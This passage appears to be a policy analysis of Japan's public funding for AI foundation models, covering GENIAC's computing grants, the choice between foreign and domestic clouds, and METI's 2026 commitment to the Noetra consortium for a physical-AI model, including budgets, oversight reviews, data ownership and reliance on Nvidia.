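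In December 2025, NEDO (2025) invited bids for a broader study of how the state should support foundation models and how to get the most from GENIAC. The study could improve later cycles, but it would not be an independent audit, because NEDO is commissioning it and also selects the projects.

### Can small grants produce competitive models?

GENIAC's grants are far too small to match the leading AI companies' spending on training. In the second cycle, METI offered each developer up to 100 servers with eight H100s each for six months, and a developer that needed more could arrange the rest itself. Those 800 GPUs have a combined peak speed of about 0.79 EFLOPS. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a training run, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations in six months.

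A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By that estimate, a developer using all 100 servers could train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than seven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, before the second cycle began.

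Most developers probably had far fewer than the maximum of 100 servers. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, 100 servers would cost more than 10 million dollars for six months, but the average grant in the third cycle was at most about 3 million dollars.

METI split the budget among many developers rather than one or two, arguing that Japan needs more people who can train models and more companies that use them. Engineers who have run a large training job know how to deal with failing hardware, bad data and unstable training, and they can take that knowledge to other employers. The scheme has also reached many organisations. Of the 24 recipients in the third cycle, 13 had not been in the second, and 11 of the 16 in the fourth had not been in the third.

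This is a good argument for funding the first cycles, when few Japanese teams had trained a large model, but a weaker one for funding the same companies again unless each project teaches them something new or leads to a product.

Specialised models also face competition from general ones. Nomura Research Institute, for example, wanted its third-cycle models to beat general commercial models at checking sales conversations for compliance with financial rules. Even if it succeeded, a newer general model could catch up within months, while the fourth cycle will take about a year from the opening of applications to the end of development.

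Projects that use data foreign developers cannot easily get probably have the best prospects. Mercari has its own sales records, and Direava is training a model on surgical video to predict bleeding a few seconds in advance. Sakana's project is riskier because foreign companies also want to sell agents to Japanese offices, although starting from an open model limits the cost. METI seems to accept that a competitive general model needs more concentrated funding, since its commitment to Noetra is worth up to 100 times the budget of a GENIAC cycle.

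### Foreign and domestic clouds

For the February 2024 call in the first cycle, the subsidy covered only Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. METI reserved Azure servers and allowed each developer up to 60 of them. In the second cycle, applicants had to arrange computing with a provider themselves, but they could also request servers that METI was reserving from Amazon Web Services.

Since the third cycle, developers have had to find all their computing themselves. METI lets them use any provider except public research institutes and similar bodies. This excludes AIST, even though METI was spending 40 billion yen to expand the institute's computers.

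At first, METI had little choice but to use foreign clouds. Japan's largest AI computer in late 2023, at AIST, provided about 0.8 EFLOPS, roughly as much as the 100 servers METI later offered to a single developer. By March 2025, companies with GPU cloud grants had installed about 9.8 EFLOPS. In July 2025, SoftBank finished installing more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs.

Sakana AI's fourth-cycle project now runs on Sakura Internet's Koukaryoku PHY service, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. METI's two schemes both subsidise this service, one by helping Sakura buy GPUs and the other by helping Sakana rent them. This is expensive, but it gives a domestic cloud provider a customer and keeps the training in Japan.

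Other developers may still choose foreign clouds. METI awards no points for using a domestic cloud, and applicants who will pay in foreign currency give an assumed yen-dollar exchange rate on NEDO's application form. Payments to American cloud providers add to the digital deficit that METI wants to reduce.

Training a model on a foreign provider's computers carries a security risk, because the project would stop if the provider cut off the developer halfway through. Once the model is finished, the developer can copy it to a server in Japan and keep using it without the provider. Even a model trained on Azure can therefore make Japan less dependent on foreign AI services, if somebody in Japan has the GPUs to run it. But Japan would still need computing at home to train a successor during a crisis.

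METI could favour domestic clouds in the selection, as it already favours projects with foreign customers. Developers might then face higher prices or longer waits for GPUs, which matters when they have only six months. This preference would have made little sense in early 2024, but it makes more sense now that Japan has the machines, especially after Sakura lost one large customer.

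## The 2026 commitment to one national developer, Noetra

On 30 June 2026, METI minister Ryosei Akazawa announced that Noetra and the research institute AIST would develop a national AI model for robots and other machines, a project the government calls FRONTia. METI plans to spend 387.3 billion yen on it in fiscal 2026 and about 1 trillion yen over five years, Asia Times reported.

METI wants a multimodal foundation model, which handles images, sound and other data as well as text. Other developers would use it to build "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots, cars and factory equipment.

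### One bid for everything

NEDO took applications from 24 March to 22 April. Its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) required each bid to cover a general language model, the ability to handle other kinds of data, an extension to the physical world, and a research programme alongside all three. This favoured large alliances from the start, because a company that was good only at robot vision could take part only as a member of a consortium.

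Six outside experts reviewed the bids in June. According to NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」採択審査委員会委員一覧*, they included the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a McKinsey partner and an engineer from Microsoft Japan.

The 387.3 billion yen is METI's budget for the whole project. NEDO capped any single proposal at 383.4 billion yen for the year, so Noetra and AIST probably share slightly less than the full budget. The 1 trillion yen is much less certain, because NEDO asked applicants to propose provisional budgets for the later years. Reaching 1 trillion would take about 613 billion yen more over the remaining four years, or 153 billion a year.

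### Who owns the results

NEDO commissions this work instead of subsidising it. It pays the eligible costs in full and normally adds 10% for overheads, whereas GENIAC's computing grants cover only part of the eligible costs. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* gives two main reasons: no private company in Japan is likely to be able to afford the GPUs alone, and foreign export controls could determine whether there is a market for a general model.

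In return, NEDO will own the intellectual property from Noetra's part of the work, along with most of the equipment Noetra buys for the project. NEDO wants many Japanese companies to use the model as shared infrastructure. But its *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026) lets the developer apply for exclusive use of a result, normally for up to five years and for longer if it needs more time to recover an investment. NEDO can refuse if it gives a reason, and it would have good grounds in most cases, since the state is paying for the research.

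Noetra and AIST have also promised to release the model's weights (its trained parameters) in Japan during the project, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. If many companies can download the weights, it will be hard to keep them inside the country.

### How later payments depend on progress

The project runs until March 2031, but the first contract covers only the period to March 2028. Further funding depends on progress, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (2026). METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets out the review procedure. Besides regular check-ins, outside experts assess the results every six months and decide whether the investment still makes sense. METI needs their approval to request the next year's budget and again to release the money. The government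 can also change the work, cut the budget or end the project.

| Measure | METI's target |
|---|---|
| Performance of the model | To be decided, then revised every year |
| Models released | At least one a year, fiscal 2026 to 2030 |
| Research papers at leading conferences | 30 for fiscal 2026 and 60 for fiscal 2028 |
| Use by Japanese companies working on physical AI | At least 80% of those with state support, by fiscal 2030 |
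| Japan's share of the world market for AI robots | Over 30% by 2040, worth about 20 trillion yen |

METI put off setting the most important target, performance. NEDO's explanation, which is reasonable, is that there is no established test for models that combine so many kinds of data. But reviewers who reset the target every year could lower it to whatever Noetra manages to build.

The 80% target is weak because it covers only companies that receive state support. METI could reach it by requiring those companies to use the model in return for support, even if they preferred a foreign one.

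The reviewers also had little to judge in the first year. NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August 2026, just as ministries submit their budget requests for the following year, and the cabinet normally settles the draft budget in late December. Any review of METI's fiscal 2027 request would therefore have come before Noetra had produced much. The later review, before METI releases the fiscal 2027 money, will be a better test because the first model is due at around the same time.

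### How FRONTia relates to GENIAC

FRONTia is formally separate from GENIAC. METI lists them separately in its July 2026 slides, and FRONTia is a NEDO project outside the post-5G project. FRONTia's money comes from the regular fiscal 2026 budget, while GENIAC's latest funding came from a supplementary fiscal 2025 budget.

The same METI office runs both. According to GENIAC (2026), the office's director, Takuya Watanabe, told a workshop on 17 July that FRONTia built on GENIAC and on the work of the AI Robot Association, which collects data from working robots. Another METI official, Toshikazu Okuya, told the workshop that FRONTia would work with GENIAC to create data on friction and touch. These data would add to the recordings that GENIAC's recipients already have to offer to the national model.

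### The company

SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded Noetra, which was first called Japan AI Foundation Model Development. Each took a stake of more than 10%, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that SoftBank and NEC will develop the model and Honda will be the first to use it, in self-driving cars. Sony's interest is in robotics.

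By 16 July the company had 44 investors, according to a joint release by Noetra and the four founders. They include robot makers, steel companies, Japan's three largest banks, and AI developers such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. The release lists 42 of the 44, and Toyota is not one of those listed.

Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, is a senior executive at SoftBank and led the development of SoftBank's language model, Sarashina. Daisuke Okanohara, the chief executive of Preferred Networks, leads the technical work. According to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026), he is bringing engineers from the team behind the company's own language model, PLaMo, including the team's head, Daisuke Tanaka. Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, many of whom would first need training.

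AIST runs the research programme, which covers efficient learning, vision, speech, robotics and AI agents. Two of its five directors, Shinji Watanabe and Graham Neubig, work at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

### Three stages to 2030

Noetra is starting with a reasoning model that handles Japanese well and follows instructions. At this stage, METI is aiming only for basic performance similar to that of the open models Japanese companies commonly use. The first version could appear by March 2027, with an improved one every year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

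By fiscal 2028, Noetra plans to develop an "omni-modal" model that processes text, images, video and audio together. NEDO also wants it to produce synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training other models. For instance, a robot maker with only a few recordings of dropped parts could generate thousands of variations. These must be physically correct, because if objects in the generated videos slip less easily than real ones, a robot that learns from them may grip too loosely.

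The last stage, planned for fiscal 2030, is meant to deal with this problem. Noetra wants to build a model that understands space and physical properties, which it calls "Real-world Native AI". This includes a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, such as what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. Other companies would then adapt Noetra's work to their own machines.

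### The computing

Noetra will start by using rented computers in Japan. SoftBank intends to provide some of the infrastructure. If that includes GPUs covered by SoftBank's 2024 grant, the state will subsidise them twice, as it does when Sakana AI rents from Sakura Internet.

The company also plans its own data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. That is about 34 times the most GPUs METI offered any developer in GENIAC's second cycle, and each one is much faster. Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the centre's peak speed at 30 or more times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's computer. IDC's figure is for 8-bit calculations, so it cannot be compared directly with METI's half-precision target of 60 EFLOPS.

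Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 55,000 dollars per Rubin GPU, or about 1.5 billion dollars for all of them. That is roughly 240 billion yen, more than 60% of the project's first-year budget, not counting networking and cooling. Since construction starts only after fiscal 2026 ends, Noetra will probably have to order equipment in advance or carry money over.

Electricity will also be a large cost. NVIDIA (2026) gives the centre's capacity as 140 megawatts. At an assumed price of 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power would cost about 25 billion yen a year, a sixth of the average budget for the later years.

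### Why build a Japanese model?

Tamba's argument is about business continuity. He told Asia Times that a manufacturer whose production line depends on a foreign AI model could suddenly lose access if a foreign government changed its laws or international relations worsened, and its factory would stop. He also worries that confidential information could leak abroad.

The example fits a model that runs on its developer's servers better than an open model, because a factory can keep using open weights it has already downloaded. METI's slides show that Japanese companies already use foreign open models. These companies could fall behind gradually if foreign developers stopped releasing new versions. A national developer is a better answer to that risk than to a sudden shutdown, which a company could also guard against by keeping a spare open model.

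Sakana AI's Fugu service, released in June 2026, offers another way to reduce the danger. It coordinates several companies' models so that customers don't depend on one supplier. This approach costs the state far less than a national model, but it would give little protection if restrictions affected many foreign models at once.

NEDO adds an argument about energy. Japan imports most of its fuel, and when Japanese developers build on foreign models, foreign companies decide how much electricity those models need. This is a weaker reason to spend 1 trillion yen, because foreign developers also pay for electricity and want to use less of it.

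The industrial case for Noetra rests on METI's existing argument about workplace data. Akazawa wants Noetra to use Japanese data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the decommissioning of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. He does not expect it to beat OpenAI at general AI. Factories are probably the most promising source, since they repeat similar tasks many times. Records from a damaged reactor are rare, but a robot may learn little from them about ordinary work.

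### Should one consortium get the money?

Concentrating resources in one developer has clear advantages when GPUs and experienced engineers are both scarce. IDC considers Noetra's technical leadership sound because it brings together people from Sarashina and PLaMo.

The commitment to Noetra has left Japan with fewer independent teams. Asia Times wrote that Noetra would deserve a good deal of scepticism if it were Japan's only effort, and pointed to Sakana AI and Preferred Networks as alternatives. Two weeks later, both appeared on Noetra's list of investors. Preferred Networks is also lending Noetra the people who built Preferred Networks' own model, so the company is less of a fallback if Noetra fails.

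AIST's research could correct a bad technical choice, but it is not a fully independent check because Okanohara and Yoshihisa Ijiri, who both work on Noetra's development strategy, also direct two of the five research areas. GENIAC provides more variety, as NEDO has selected at least ten other projects to build models for particular robots, including humanoids and digging machines. These projects are much smaller, and none would replace a general model.

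Noetra also has to satisfy 44 investors, some of which compete with one another. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries all make robots, while DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak all make machine tools. IDC warns that the companies may keep their best data to themselves, and that each may push for a model that suits its own products, leaving one that is "optimal for no one". It recommends deciding early who may see the data and where Noetra will store it.

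The three rival robot makers are cooperating on data under GENIAC, but they are making those recordings specifically for the project, with state funding. Handing over existing production records is a much bigger step because they may reveal how a company beats its competitors. NEDO's ownership of the model does not settle who controls the data.

### The wait until 2028

Noetra's own computers will start running two years after METI chose the company. Noetra will then have about nine months until NEDO's March 2029 deadline for the omni-modal model, including any time it needs to fix faults in the new data centre. Nvidia expected to produce Rubin systems in volume from the second half of 2026, so the chips may no longer be Nvidia's newest when Noetra switches them on.

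Renting GPUs reduces the problem, because Noetra can train smaller models, prepare data and build its team before the centre opens. But METI will have to decide on at least two more annual budgets before it can see what the new machines produce. By then the state will have paid for much of the hardware, which will make the project harder to stop even if the early models are poor.

### Nvidia's place in the project

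Noetra's imported chips raise the same objection as those in the GPU clouds, but its dependence on Nvidia could extend beyond chips. Nvidia also develops open models for robots, including Cosmos and Isaac GR00T. In the week that Noetra presented its plans, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki committed to building on these models, according to IDC. All three have invested in Noetra, so some of its most important future users already have a foreign alternative.

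Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports a Japanese model. At the launch on 16 July he urged Japan not to outsource its "national intellectual capital" (GENIAC, 2026). He also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia had 27,500 GPUs to sell. IDC believes Japan has accepted a position between independence and subordination, in which it relies on Nvidia for computing but tries to keep ownership of its data and models.

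This could still be worth the money if Noetra's model can do something Nvidia's free models can't. Japan may also be able to replace some of Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. Preferred Networks plans to launch new AI processors in 2027 and test them in robots with Toyota. The tests involve running models, which takes far less computing than training them, so Noetra would still need Nvidia's GPUs to train the next version.
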